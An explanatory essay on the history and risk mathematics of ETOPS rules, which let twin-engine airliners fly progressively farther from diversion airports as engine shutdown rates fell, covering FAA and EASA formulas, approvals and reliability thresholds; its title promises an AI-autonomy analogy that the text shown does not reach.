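# ETOPS: how regulators extended twin-engine flights on proven reliability, and what that implies for AI autonomy

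## The sixty-minute rule and the steps that relaxed it

ETOPS is the set of rules that allows twin-engine airliners to fly more than 60 minutes from the nearest airport where they could land. The name originally referred to extended-range flights by twin-engine aircraft. In 2007 the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), redefined it as "extended operations" because it was applying some of the same rules to passenger aircraft with three or four engines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that recommends standards to national regulators, now uses "extended diversion time operations" (EDTO). Most authorities still use the name ETOPS, according to the Airbus specialist Fortunato (2025) in *ETOPS & EDTO*.

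Until the mid-1980s, airlines crossed the oceans almost entirely in planes with three or four engines. Twin-engine planes took over as regulators let them fly farther from land, first by 15 minutes, then by an hour, then by more. The FAA (2007) counted fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month worldwide in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004.

### What the rules measure

A twin that loses an engine can keep flying, but more slowly and usually lower, and it has no thrust left if the other engine stops. Engines also drive generators and hydraulic pumps and supply compressed air. In Fortunato's comparison, a four-engine aircraft that loses one engine still has three engine-driven sources of electricity, while an ordinary twin has one. The farther away the airport, the longer the aircraft has to fly in that weakened state. Distance also matters in emergencies where the number of engines makes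 little difference, such as a fire in the cargo hold, a loss of cabin pressure or a passenger's heart attack.

A diversion is a flight to an airport other than the planned destination. ETOPS limits diversion time, which is the flying time to an adequate airport in still air, at an approved speed with one engine shut down. An adequate airport meets the landing requirements for the aircraft and can be used by the airline in a diversion. Whether the weather there is good enough on the day is checked separately.

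A limit in minutes defines a circle on the map around each adequate airport. If a twin flies at 400 knots on one engine, a 60-minute limit lets the airline plan routes anywhere within 400 nautical miles of an adequate airport. A 180-minute limit extends the radius to 1,200 nautical miles, so each circle covers nine times the area. Fortunato gives the example of a flight from Mauritius to Perth across the Indian Ocean. The middle of the route lies outside the 60-minute circles, so a twin needs ETOPS approval to fly it.

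The approved limit assumes still air, so a real diversion into a headwind can last longer. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), the circular on how airlines apply, permits this as long as the flight stays inside its approved area and meets the planning rules for equipment that works only for a limited time. For limits beyond 180 minutes, planners have to allow for wind and temperature.

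The other basic measure is the in-flight shutdown, or IFSD, when an engine stops working in the air because it broke, because ice or some object got into it, or because the crew turned it off as a precaution. The FAA counts even a brief stoppage after which the engine runs normally for the rest of the flight. It does not count an engine that stops and immediately relights by itself, or one that gives too little thrust but keeps running. The IFSD rate is the number of shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, usually averaged over the latest 12 months. An hour's flight in a twin adds two engine-hours. Regulators later made this rate a condition of longer flights.

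### Piston engines and the hour's limit

DeSantis (2013), in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, a legal history of ETOPS, traces the concern about engine failure far from an airport to the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which aimed in part to have airports close enough together that a disabled aircraft could glide to one. In 1935 the US Bureau of Air Commerce restricted night flights over rough terrain to multi-engine aircraft that could fly on one engine.

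The modern limit descends directly from a 1936 rule that required an airline seeking approval for a route to show that there were usable landing fields along it at least every 100 miles. Accounts differ on which aircraft this covered. The FAA's 2008 circular describes it as a requirement for aircraft with two piston engines. The first ETOPS circular, the FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), describes it as applying to every aircraft operating under the rule, whatever the terrain. *Ocean Hops With ETOPS*, from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, also describes it as covering airline flights in general, over land or water.

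By 1945 US regulators had changed the limit from miles to minutes of flying time. Aircraft with two or three engines had to stay within 45 minutes of an adequate airport at normal cruising speed. The 60-minute rule followed in 1953 and also covered every aircraft with fewer than four engines, but the time was now calculated at the speed the aircraft could fly with one engine out.

Engines of the day failed often enough to justify caution. In 1952, by the figures DeSantis cites, a piston engine failed on average once every 4,000 flight hours, or 0.25 times per 1,000 hours, and a double failure occurred about once every 8 million flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 200 aircraft each flying 2,500 hours a year would average one double failure every 16 years. The 8 million figure matches a simple calculation. Either of two engines can fail first, at a combined rate of 2 in 4,000 per hour, and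 the other engine then has a 1 in 4,000 chance of failing during the next hour, which gives 1 in 8 million. The calculation holds only if the failures are independent.

Today's jet engines are far more reliable than the piston engines of the 1950s. An ICAO training course puts the difference at a factor of 100. Fortunato gives about 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours as typical for jets, which is one twenty-fifth of the 1952 figure. The two comparisons may cover different engines or define failure differently.

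A second weakness of piston engines was that more powerful ones failed more often, which explains why regulators counted engines at all. A designer could get the same total horsepower from two big engines or four smaller, more reliable ones. Fortunato works through an example from a 1953 ICAO report in which even the first engine failure was less likely on the four-engine aircraft, although it had twice as many engines. The number of engines was therefore a fair proxy for safety in 1953, because an aircraft with more engines had fewer failures for the same power and more engines left after one failed.

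Four-engine aircraft of the period were only relatively reliable. Their engines failed often, but the aircraft could keep flying on the ones that remained. DeSantis reports that the Boeing Stratocruiser, which had four engines, was nicknamed "the Boeing trimotor", and that one Lockheed Constellation had five engine failures on a single round trip across the North Atlantic.

In practice the 1953 rule barely restricted airlines at first, because the twins of the time, such as the Douglas DC-3, mostly lacked the range for ocean routes. Two features of the rule became much more important later. It applied over deserts and forests as well as water, and it contained an exception that let the regulator authorize longer distances after considering the terrain, the kind of operation and the aircraft's performance. For more than half a century, the regulator granted every extension for twins under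 this exception. According to the 1985 circular, the judgment behind each deviation from the rule "was never limited to engine reliability alone".

ICAO published its own recommendation in 1953, and it was looser. Aircraft should stay within 90 minutes of a landing area, with the time measured at cruising speed with *all* engines running. Since an aircraft covers more ground per minute with every engine working, DeSantis reckons ICAO's 90 minutes as roughly equal to 120 under the American method, or double the US limit. (By the same conversion, the 45 minutes of 1945 and the 60 of 1953 come out at about the same distance, if "normal cruising speed" in 1945 meant all engines running. The 1953 rule may have changed the clock more than the map.)

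An aircraft was exempt from ICAO's 90-minute limit if it could fly the route with two engines out, which no twin can do. Many countries took this to mean that twins could fly up to the limit, and from 1976 airlines flew the Airbus A300, the first wide-body twin, across the North Atlantic, the Bay of Bengal and the Indian Ocean on that basis. An ICAO official wrote in 1984 that the drafters had never had twins in mind. Australian Aviation's *ETOPS Comes of Age* describes these flights as a very small percentage of all twin-engine flying, so they provided little evidence for allowing more.

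### Jets and the first exceptions

The calculation behind the rule did not hold for jet engines. They have fewer moving parts than piston engines, their parts rotate smoothly, and they do not become less reliable as they grow more powerful. One sign of this reliability is the maximum overhaul interval the FAA allowed for turbine engines, which rose from 1,000 hours in 1958 to 8,000 by 1968. When failure rates don't rise with power, more engines mean more chances of a failure, and Fortunato points out that an engine failure is now more likely on a four-engine jet than on a twin. The twin's remaining disadvantage is that it has only one engine left after a failure.

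Three-engine aircraft got relief first. Boeing was about to deliver the three-engine 727 and was telling customers that each engine would be less than a third as likely to shut down as a piston engine on the older Douglas DC-6. In 1963 the FAA proposed treating three-engine jets much like four-engine ones. It cited the general dependability of turbine engines and the fact that a three-engine aircraft that loses one engine still has two. On routes more than 90 minutes from an airport, three-engine jets had to meet the same climb requirement with two engines out as four-engine aircraft. The exemption took effect in 1964, and Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018), a briefing for airlines, lists it as "tri-jet relief". From then on, the 60-minute rule applied only to twins. Manufacturers responded with larger three-engine jets for long routes, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and the Lockheed L-1011.

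The first exception for twins came in 1977, and it owed as much to geography as to engines. Eastern Airlines had agreed to buy A300s and wanted to fly them from New York to San Juan. The FAA let it fly up to 75 minutes from an airport, and also let Air Florida fly Boeing 737s from New York to Port-au-Prince. The Caribbean and western Atlantic, which the FAA still classes as "benign", have many airports, reliable communications and air traffic control, and mild, stable weather. The FAA's 2003 proposal for a permanent rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes*, does not count these as ETOPS flights, because the agency had approved them one by one before any formal program existed.

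### TWA Flight 810

On February 1, 1985, Trans World Airlines Flight 810 carried paying passengers from Boston to Paris on a Boeing 767. Histories usually treat it as the first ETOPS flight. It appears to have flown under a 75-minute limit, although many popular accounts describe it as the first flight to use the 120-minute limit. The FAA did not issue its 120-minute circular until June 6, four months later. DeSantis, citing trade reporting from the same month, writes that TWA had permission for 75 minutes under the draft of that circular, and that the farthest point of the route was 75 minutes from a suitable airport. Australian Aviation gives the same figure. It adds that Air Canada had begun flying 767s between Toronto and Bermuda at 75 minutes in December 1983, so TWA's distance was not new even for that aircraft.

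The preparation was new. TWA had refitted the aircraft to meet the draft requirements. Eleven FAA representatives on board watched the engine readings, and a data link sent engine performance to the ground during the flight. The flight computer could redirect the aircraft to an alternate airport at the push of a button. As Flight 810 approached Ireland, a pilot on the open radio frequency asked, "Are they still both running?" They were, and the aircraft landed in Paris six hours and 32 minutes after takeoff.

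The extra 15 minutes shortened the route by only 76 nautical miles compared with a track inside the 60-minute limit, and the flight still took 20 to 30 minutes longer than a direct one. The 767 appealed to airlines because it burned about 10,000 pounds of fuel an hour, 7,000 pounds less than the three-engine L-1011 that normally flew the route.

### The steps since 1977

The table gives the main US steps and, at the end, the first aircraft approved for the longest times.

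| Year | Diversion time | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 75 minutes | Caribbean and western Atlantic; separate permission for each airline |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | First ETOPS circular, in June; 15% more (138 minutes) in some cases |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | Second circular, in December; normally after a year of flying at 120 |
| 1995 | 180 minutes at entry into service | Boeing 777, with tests and analysis in place of a service record |
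| 2000 | 207 minutes | North Pacific only, flight by flight, when no airport within 180 minutes is usable |
| 2007 | 240 minutes and beyond | ETOPS becomes a regulation; 240 in certain areas, longer between named pairs of cities |
| 2009 | 240 minutes | Airbus A330 |
| 2011 | 330 minutes | Boeing 777; first airline flight in 2015 |

Regulators relaxed the rule unevenly. The FAA dropped the 138-minute allowance when it introduced 180 minutes in 1988, then restored it in 1994 because airlines needed a limit between 120 and 180 minutes. According to Air & Space's *Old Faithful*, European authorities held their own airlines to 120 minutes for a year when the FAA cleared the 777 for 180 minutes from its first day in service. Airbus dates the first such early approval to its A330 in 1994.

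The 180-minute limit brought most of the practical gain. Under the 120-minute limit, a twin could cross the North Atlantic but could not fly from the US mainland to Hawaii. At 180 minutes, it could reach nearly everywhere except the far south, a small part of the South Pacific and, in some winter weather, the area around the North Pole. Later steps opened those regions or allowed flights on days when weather or politics closed the airports a route relied on.

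The longer limits are more restricted. An airline approved for 120 or 180 minutes may use that limit anywhere in the world. An airline may use the 207-minute limit, or the 240-minute limit in the northern regions, only as an exception for a particular flight and a stated reason, and it must tell the crew why. It must also make every effort to plan the flight within 180 minutes. The FAA reasoned in 2003 that risk rises with the length of a diversion, so even very reliable engines do not justify flying farther from an airport than a route requires.

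### Two approvals and two aims

The FAA's first circular, in 1985, required two separate approvals before an airline could use the 120-minute limit, one for the aircraft and one for the airline. The FAA has kept both requirements for that limit and for every longer one.

Type design approval comes first. The manufacturer applies, and the regulator decides whether a particular combination of aircraft model and engine model is fit for ETOPS. A 767 with General Electric engines and a 767 with Pratt & Whitney engines need separate approvals. The regulator reviews the design. The aircraft needs at least three independent generators, for example, and if it relies on its auxiliary power unit, a small turbine usually in the tail, that unit must start reliably after hours in the cold at high altitude. In the original scheme, the regulator also reviewed the engine's service record on every aircraft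 of that combination worldwide, whichever airline flew it. The findings go into a CMP document, which lists the configuration, maintenance and procedural requirements an aircraft must meet to fly ETOPS.

Operational approval is the regulator's permission for a particular airline to fly ETOPS with that combination. The airline applies with evidence about its maintenance, its training and how it plans and follows its flights. According to Fortunato, the first approval shows that the aircraft is capable, while operational approval shows that the operator is ready. Both are needed because, according to the 1985 circular, poor maintenance or operating practice can invalidate the regulator's conclusions about the design.

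Both approvals have two aims, which the FAA calls "preclude and protect". The first is to prevent diversions through reliable engines and systems, and through maintenance that catches a fault before it stops an engine. The second is to make sure that any diversion that does happen ends safely. This requires enough fuel to reach the alternate airport even after an engine failure or a loss of cabin pressure, a forecast of weather good enough to land there, and a working radio or satellite link. Equipment that can run out must also last until the plane lands. For example, the gas that suppresses a cargo fire must last for the longest planned diversion plus 15 minutes.

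The second aim would be needed even if engines never failed, because aircraft divert for sick passengers and smoke as well as for mechanical trouble. The FAA found in 2008 that twins and larger aircraft divert at comparable rates.

On March 17, 2003, United Airlines Flight 842, a Boeing 777, was over the Pacific on its way from Auckland to Los Angeles when the crew got warnings of low oil and then high oil temperature in one engine. They reduced the engine to idle. If the temperature had settled, the event would not have counted as a shutdown. It kept rising, so they shut the engine down about three hours from the nearest airport, Honolulu. After checking the weather there, they chose Kona, on the island of Hawaii, flew for 177 minutes into headwinds on the remaining engine, and landed safely. The cause was a failed bearing. The measures meant to prevent an engine failure had not worked,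 and those meant to protect the flight after a failure worked only because the second engine kept running.

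## Calculating the risk that both engines fail independently

The second engine of Flight 842 had to run alone for 177 minutes. Before regulators could allow diversions that long, they needed to estimate how often an engine would fail in that time. Their calculations, like the one for piston engines, multiply the chances of two independent failures, meaning failures with separate causes. Regulators can estimate both chances from the engine's shutdown record.

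### The safety target

*Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Aeroplanes ETOPS Certification and Operation* (2010), guidance from the European regulator EASA (AMC 20-6), puts the rate for modern jets at about 0.3 fatal accidents per million flying hours, from all causes. ETOPS twins have to do at least as well. EASA then divides this rate among the possible causes of an accident and allots one hundredth of it, or 3 accidents per billion flying hours, to independent failures that take away all thrust.

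EASA doesn't derive the one hundredth. It says only that it is using proportions "previously considered appropriate", so the target is partly a convention. By EASA's account, most accidents involving engines have begun when parts of an engine burst through its casing, a crew mishandled a failure, or a single cause affected both engines. Those events need most of the allowance, so a small share for independent failures does make sense.

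If the 1,000 daily ETOPS flights in 2004 had each lasted eight hours, they would have totaled about 2.9 million flight hours a year. If the risk were exactly at the target, both engines on a flight would fail independently about once in 114 years.

For diversions longer than 180 minutes, EASA sets a stricter goal of 1 in a billion per flight hour, the level that aviation rules call "extremely improbable". It explains that the older target assumed higher shutdown rates than those of modern engines. Keeping that target would have allowed safety to fall below the level airlines had already reached.

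The FAA had set its own targets in the 1985 circular, allowing 1 in a billion per hour for independent failures caused by the design and 10 in a billion per hour for independent failures of every kind. The second target allows more than three times the failure rate of the European one. Under the circular, the calculation complemented engineering judgment, which carried more weight in the decision.

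### The European formula

For limits up to 180 minutes, EASA calculated the acceptable shutdown rates with a formula from an ICAO working paper of February 1984. It publishes a chart of the results but not the formula. According to *ETOPS IFSD Risk Calculator* (Heinzerling, 2012), a Boeing patent application, regulators use about a dozen such formulas and leave most of them out of the rules because they are only rough approximations.

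For diversions beyond 180 minutes, EASA does print a formula:

p = [2 × Cr × (T − t) × Mr × t] / T

- p is the probability, per flight hour, that both engines fail independently.
- T is the planned length of the flight in hours.
- t is the diversion time in hours.
- Cr is the shutdown rate of an engine in cruise.
- Mr is the shutdown rate of an engine at maximum continuous thrust, the highest thrust it may sustain without a time limit. Crews normally use this setting on the remaining engine after the other has shut down.

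The first part, 2 × Cr × (T − t), is the chance that one of the two engines fails in cruise. It covers only the first T − t hours because after that the destination itself is less than t hours away. The second part, Mr × t, is the chance that the other engine fails during the diversion. Multiplying the two parts gives the risk for the whole flight, and dividing that by T gives the risk per hour.

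EASA assumes that engines shut down half as often in cruise as they do overall, and twice as often at maximum continuous thrust. The half and the double cancel out when multiplied. If r is the overall shutdown rate per engine-hour, the formula becomes

p = 2 × r² × t × (T − t) / T

EASA's example is a 20-hour flight on which one engine fails after 10 hours. The overall rate is 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, so the cruise rate is 0.005 and the rate at maximum continuous thrust is 0.02. Over the first 10 hours, two engines at the cruise rate have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure. Over the next 10 hours, the remaining engine at the higher rate has a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 50 million chance per flight that both engines fail, or 1 in a billion per flight hour, which just meets the stricter goal.

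The table compares this with two eight-hour flights. Each flight uses the shutdown rate US rules allow for its diversion time, 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.05 for 120 minutes.

| Flight | Diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that one engine fails | Chance that the other then fails | Both, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 10 hours | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in a billion |
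| 8 hours | 3 hours | 0.02 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8,300 | 1.5 in a billion |
| 8 hours | 2 hours | 0.05 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 5,000 | 7.5 in a billion |

The risk on the flight with the three-hour diversion is half the European target of 3 in a billion. The risk on the flight with the two-hour diversion is two and a half times the target, even though that flight stays closer to an airport. It would need an engine failure rate of about 0.032 to meet the target. Its risk is still within the FAA's 1985 limit of 10 in a billion, so the same engine could pass the FAA's test and fail the European one.

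Both eight-hour cases use the formula outside the range for which EASA published it, so they are only indicative. But EASA's chart for the shorter limits supports the same conclusion, since its scale for acceptable rates runs from 0.02 to 0.04, below the 0.05 rate.

For a flight of a given length, p is highest when the diversion takes half the flight time, so EASA's example is the worst case for a 20-hour flight. When the diversion is short compared with the flight, p is close to 2 × r² × t. For the piston engines of 1952 and a one-hour diversion, this gives the old figure of 1 in 8 million, and the value of r is what changed between 1952 and 2010.

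Because r is squared, the risk depends more on the shutdown rate than on diversion time. To keep the risk on a 20-hour flight at 1 in a billion per hour, a three-hour diversion requires a shutdown rate of about 0.014 per 1,000 engine hours, and a ten-hour diversion requires 0.010. Reducing the shutdown rate by less than a third therefore allows a diversion more than three times as long.

Squaring also means that a fleet average can understate the risk. If half the aircraft have engines that shut down at a rate of 0.005 and the other half at 0.015, the average is 0.01, but the fleet's risk is 25% higher than if every aircraft were at 0.01.

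### How sound the assumptions are

EASA says both adjustment factors, one half and two, come from engine manufacturers' ten years of data on large jet engines. Later figures support the factor of one half. Heinzerling counts 62 shutdowns in 15.4 million engine-hours on one aircraft type between July 2005 and June 2008. Of these, 31 happened during climb, 23 during cruise and 8 during descent. The climb takes about 20 minutes, so an engine was about 17 times as likely to shut down in an hour of climbing as in an hour of cruising. The cruise rate was 0.44 of the overall rate.

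The factor of two is less certain. Heinzerling writes that, according to the manufacturers, running alone hardly raises an engine's shutdown rate, so the factor is very close to one. He supports this by pointing out that no such second failure has ever happened, but that is weak evidence. If each of the 62 shutdowns had led to an hour on one engine, at twice the type's overall shutdown rate, the expected number of second failures would be about 0.0005. Even if the true factor were fifty, nobody should expect to find one in that record.

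The factor matters less than the overall rate because the formula squares the rate but not the factor. Lowering the factor from two to one halves the result, while tripling the overall rate multiplies the result by nine. The FAA's 1985 circular allowed its specialists to assume a higher rate for the second engine if the data were sparse or the trend was getting worse.

Heinzerling objects mainly that the usual equations average the risk over a whole flight and combine several cautious assumptions. His method divides the flight into five phases, from climb to descent, each with its own shutdown rate and time to the nearest airport. It also allows for restarts. Of the 23 engines that shut down in cruise, 5 could have run again, for example because the crew had reacted to a false warning. For a 9.1-hour flight under the 180-minute limit, he calculates a total risk on the order of 1 in 10 billion.

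Boeing sells twins and wanted longer limits, and the patent application states that the method should encourage regulators to grant them. But the low result is due more to the better engines than to the finer model. Heinzerling uses the type's actual shutdown rate of 0.004. With that rate and a three-hour diversion, EASA's simple formula gives about 6 in 10 billion for the same flight, compared with about 37 in 10 billion at a rate of 0.01.

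A cruder calculation gives a result close to EASA's. Defense Daily quotes Pierre Sprey, whom it describes as a statistical expert, as calculating a risk of 1.92 in 100 million for a three-hour diversion with an engine failure rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours. The article presents this as a rate per hour of engine operation, but the arithmetic fits the risk for an entire eight-hour flight, which is 2.4 in a billion per flight hour. EASA's formula gives 1.5 in a billion because it counts first failures only in the first five hours, while Sprey's figure matches a count over all eight. For independent failures, the choice of equation changes the answer by a factor of a few.

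### The FAA's exposure index

EASA's calculation rests on a judgment about how many accidents are tolerable. In its 2003 proposal, the FAA started from existing practice instead. It considered the safety record of ETOPS excellent and wanted to let twins fly the same routes as larger aircraft with no substantial change in risk. For that, it needed only a way to compare routes.

The FAA objected that a limit on diversion time is "one-dimensional". It depends only on the farthest point of a route, although an engine can fail anywhere along it. Under a 180-minute limit, a flight that reaches the line once is as acceptable as one that stays near it for hours. The limit also doesn't account for the extra hours in the air on a longer route or for a better engine.

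The replacement is the ETOPS exposure index:

index = L × D × E²

L is the length of the route and D is the average distance to a diversion airport, both in nautical miles. The FAA calls L × D the footprint area of the route. E is the number of shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and it appears twice because both engines have to fail.

The FAA's example is a route of 5,500 nautical miles under the 180-minute limit, with an average distance of 800 nautical miles to an airport and engines at 0.02:

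5,500 × 800 × 0.02² = 1,760

The number represents the risk that regulators were already accepting. It is not a probability, and it is meaningful only when compared with the numbers for other routes.

If the shutdown rate halves to 0.01, E² falls from 0.0004 to 0.0001, so the footprint can be four times as large for the same index. The FAA gives two ways to use the extra area. The average distance to an airport could rise from 800 to 3,200 miles on the same route, or the route length could double to 11,000 miles and the average distance to 1,600 miles.

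The 3,200-mile case is impossible, because even if a 5,500-mile route had no airport between its two ends, the nearer end would be 1,375 miles away on average. But it does show how little the engines still restrict the route. By the same arithmetic, at a rate of 0.01, any direct route of up to about 8,400 nautical miles stays within an index of 1,760, even with no airport along the way.

The FAA's advisory working group, which included airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions, compared several other equations and reached a similar conclusion. In its report, part of the FAA's *Extended Range Operations with Two-Engine Aircraft* (2000), the group found that a rate of 0.01 is low enough to make an independent double failure extremely improbable for a diversion of any length. ICAO now requires a world-fleet rate below 0.01 for diversions of more than 180 minutes.

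The index measures risk per flight, while EASA's formula measures risk per hour. If an 11,000-mile flight and a 5,500-mile flight have the same index, they are equally risky for a passenger, but the longer flight is half as risky per mile. When regulators extend a limit, they therefore have to decide whether to hold risk constant per flight or per hour.

### Aircraft with three and four engines

The working group also asked how unreliable the engines of a three- or four-engine aircraft could be before it ran the same risk as a twin at 0.01. The group first had to decide how many engine failures would bring the aircraft down. US rules already set performance requirements for these aircraft with two engines out, so the group assumed that losing three would be fatal on either type, which means that the fourth engine adds no safety under this assumption.

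The equivalent rates were about 0.2 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for three engines and 0.1 for four, so an engine could shut down 20 times as often as the twin's on a three-engine aircraft and 10 times as often on a four-engine one.

The four-engine aircraft needs more reliable engines than the three-engine aircraft because it has more ways to lose three. Four engines could fail first instead of three, then three instead of two, and then two instead of one. The ratios 4/3, 3/2 and 2 multiply to 4, so at the same shutdown rate the four-engine aircraft is four times as likely to lose three engines. This risk grows with the cube of the shutdown rate, so the rate has to be lower by a factor of the cube root of four, about 1.6, which fits the group's rounded figures.

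A simplified calculation gives nearly the same rates. It leaves out the adjustments for thrust and assumes that one engine fails in cruise and the others during the diversion:

- two engines: 2 × r² × (T − t) × t
- three engines: 3 × r³ × (T − t) × t²
- four engines: 12 × r³ × (T − t) × t²

For a ten-hour diversion, the two larger aircraft would have the same risk as a twin with a rate of 0.01 if their own rates were 0.19 and 0.12.

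The assumption about the fourth engine is cautious, since crews have landed four-engine aircraft safely on one engine. Even so, the FAA saw no need to set a shutdown rate as a condition for larger aircraft, because modern engines are far below 0.1. The piston engines of 1952, at 0.25, would have been too unreliable for either type by this standard.

In the simplified calculation, with a shutdown rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours and a ten-hour diversion, an independent loss of critical thrust is more than 1,000 times less likely on a four-engine aircraft than on a twin. But the twin's risk is already only about 1 in a billion per hour, so reducing it further would barely lower the overall accident rate of 300 in a billion per hour from which EASA began.

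### What the models leave out

Some of the simplifications make the risk look higher than it is. EASA's formula assumes every first failure happens at the full diversion time from an airport, although much of a real route is closer to one. It doesn't allow for restarting an engine, and it counts every loss of both engines as a catastrophe, although crews have glided to safe landings. Heinzerling's results suggest that correcting for the route and for restarts would lower the estimate by less than a factor of ten.

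Assuming that engines fail independently understates the risk, and the error can be large. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the chance that the second engine fails for an unrelated reason during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If 1 shutdown in 17,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the total risk would double. If 1 in 1,000 did, shared causes would add about 17 times the independent risk. Defense Daily discusses the 1 in 1,000 case but prints an increase of 1,668 times, which fits 1 shutdown in 10. The 62 shutdowns in Heinzerling's data are far too few to rule out a share of 1 in 1,000.

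When the FAA proposed the index, it said that the biggest threat to long flights, whatever the number of engines, was the loss of several engines through a shared cause, a cascade or fuel exhaustion. In a cascade, the first failure leads to the second. A worn engine may fail, for example, when the crew raises its thrust to make up for the lost one. EASA's doubled rate for the second engine may cover some cascades, but neither model covers shared causes or fuel exhaustion.

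The models also cover only the loss of thrust. According to working group figures reported by Defense Daily, half of all diversions have non-technical causes, about a quarter come from faults outside the engines, and only about a quarter start with an engine. The working group therefore made its thrust model one of three parts of its risk assessment. The other two cover failures in the aircraft's other systems and how the airline plans and conducts the flight.

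## Engine shutdown records as the test for longer flights

The risk formulas depend most on the shutdown rate, which regulators take from the service history of engines already flying. From 1988 they also set a threshold for this rate, which an engine had to meet before a twin could fly farther from an airport.

### How regulators count shutdowns

The manufacturer calculates the shutdown rate by dividing the number of in-flight shutdowns in the past 12 months by the hours the engines ran in that period. Each month it adds the newest month's figures and drops those from a year earlier, so every shutdown counts for a year. Defense Daily calculates that a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours means one shutdown in about 6,200 eight-hour flights, or roughly one a week when airlines fly 1,000 ETOPS flights a day. The FAA estimates that, at the same rate, a single aircraft would have two shutdowns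 in its life.

Manufacturers calculate the shutdown rate for the world fleet, which includes aircraft that never fly far from an airport. Approval of the design depends on this rate. Each airline also calculates a rate for its own aircraft.

Regulators would have had almost no shutdowns to count if they had looked only at the remote parts of ETOPS flights, even though those parts seem more relevant. By May 1987, according to DeSantis, one General Electric engine model used on the 767 had shut down 27 times, but never in the part of an ETOPS flight more than 60 minutes from an airport. The 767's Pratt & Whitney engine had not shut down in that part of a flight since September 1985.

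The world-fleet rate also depends on flight length. Engines shut down much more often while climbing than while cruising. By Heinzerling's figures, an engine on eight-hour flights would have a rate about 40% lower than the same engine on three-hour flights, because it climbs less often. A combination that mostly flies short routes therefore looks less reliable than it would be over an ocean. EASA looks at the trend per flight as well as per hour.

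Airlines argued over the definition of a shutdown because each counted event raised their shutdown rate. When the FAA proposed its permanent rule in 2003, Continental and United objected that the wording would count events in which the crew had not shut the engine down. Continental added that modern engines can detect a flameout and relight themselves. The FAA agreed not to count these automatic relights, because an engine that relights itself is working as the agency certified it to.

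The FAA counts a shutdown even if the pilot restarts the engine and it then runs normally, despite objections from some in the industry. A pilot may briefly switch an engine off and on again when the airflow through its compressor breaks down, which can stop it responding to the throttle. Others wanted a broader definition that included engines stuck at a useless level of thrust, because such an engine does little for the aircraft even if nobody shuts it down. The FAA leaves these cases out, mainly because it had always done so.

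The FAA also starts counting shutdowns when the wheels leave the ground, while EASA starts slightly earlier, at the speed beyond which the crew is committed to taking off. Boeing wanted to divide the number of shutdowns by hours in flight instead of engine-hours, which include time on the ground. The FAA kept engine-hours because the industry was already tracking them in 1985. Including ground time makes the official rate slightly lower than the rate per hour in the air.

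Under this definition, the shutdown rate excludes cases in which the crew only throttles a failing engine back to idle, as the crew of Flight 842 first did. EASA partly closes this gap by asking manufacturers to report every case in which an engine produced less thrust than intended or the crew reduced thrust below normal, and the number of engines that airlines removed unexpectedly. For each shutdown, it also asks for the serial numbers, symptoms, weather and reason.

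### From fixing every fault to a numerical limit

The 1985 circular had targets for the risk of losing both engines, but it set no shutdown rate that an engine had to meet. The FAA instead took what it later called a "fix all problems" approach. Its specialists identified the causes of engine trouble on a candidate aircraft and wrote the remedies into the CMP document, the list of ETOPS requirements for that aircraft. Much of the document refers to manufacturers' service bulletins and maintenance manuals.

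DeSantis reports that 13,000 ETOPS flights between May 1985 and December 1986 had 25 reported events. In 21 of them the aircraft turned back or diverted, and six happened more than 60 minutes from an airport. An FAA official admitted being a little surprised at how often engines gave trouble in the first six months of ETOPS flights. In three cases, maintenance errors caused an oil shortage that forced the crew to shut down an engine. In one of these, mechanics had not tightened a part on a gearbox.

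As new faults appeared, the FAA kept revising the CMP documents, and airlines had to upgrade aircraft it had already approved. Several airlines objected that they had no say in the changes. Without a standard for acceptable reliability, any new fault could justify another upgrade. According to DeSantis, a 1987 report that the FAA had commissioned from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found no clear statement of how regulators were assessing the risk.

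The second circular, in December 1988, supplied the missing numbers. A combination needed a rate of about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes and 0.02 for 180 minutes. (DeSantis writes that the FAA's draft of 1984 already contained the 0.05 limit, but his footnote for it cites the 1988 circular. The FAA's own history says that it approved aircraft under the first circular without a defined reliability standard.)

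The limits changed what the FAA could demand of airlines. In an April 1990 memo, its managers decided to add requirements to a CMP document only if an airframe-engine combination missed its reliability target or another unsafe condition arose. Even then, the agency would have to issue an airworthiness directive. Manufacturers could still offer improvements, but the FAA would no longer make them compulsory for an engine that was meeting its target. This made requirements more predictable for airlines, but it also meant that a known fault could stay in service if it was not dangerous in itself and the overall shutdown rate was good enough.

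### From 120 to 180 minutes

Under the 1988 scheme, a combination first needed at least 250,000 engine-hours in service. The FAA could accept fewer if the manufacturer could make up for the shortfall, for example with experience of the engine on another aircraft. When the agency circulated its first draft in 1984, the 767 with Pratt & Whitney engines had passed that mark with 276,920 hours, while the General Electric version had 191,400. The 250,000-hour requirement and the limits of 0.05 and 0.02 were still in the US regulations in September 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints them.

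Once the combination had enough hours, its shutdown rate determined the next step. If the rate was between 0.02 and 0.05, the FAA reviewed the cause of every shutdown. The manufacturer then had to show that a list of fixes would bring the rate down to 0.02. The fixes went into the CMP document, and the combination could fly at 120 minutes. After a year at 120 minutes, it became eligible for 180.

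Suppose that a combination had 10 shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, a rate of 0.04 per 1,000 engine-hours, and that engineers found remedies for the causes of six. The other four shutdowns give a rate of 0.016, which is low enough for 180 minutes. But that rate is a forecast, which assumes that the remedies work and introduce no new faults. The year at 120 minutes gave regulators time to check the forecast before they let the aircraft go farther.

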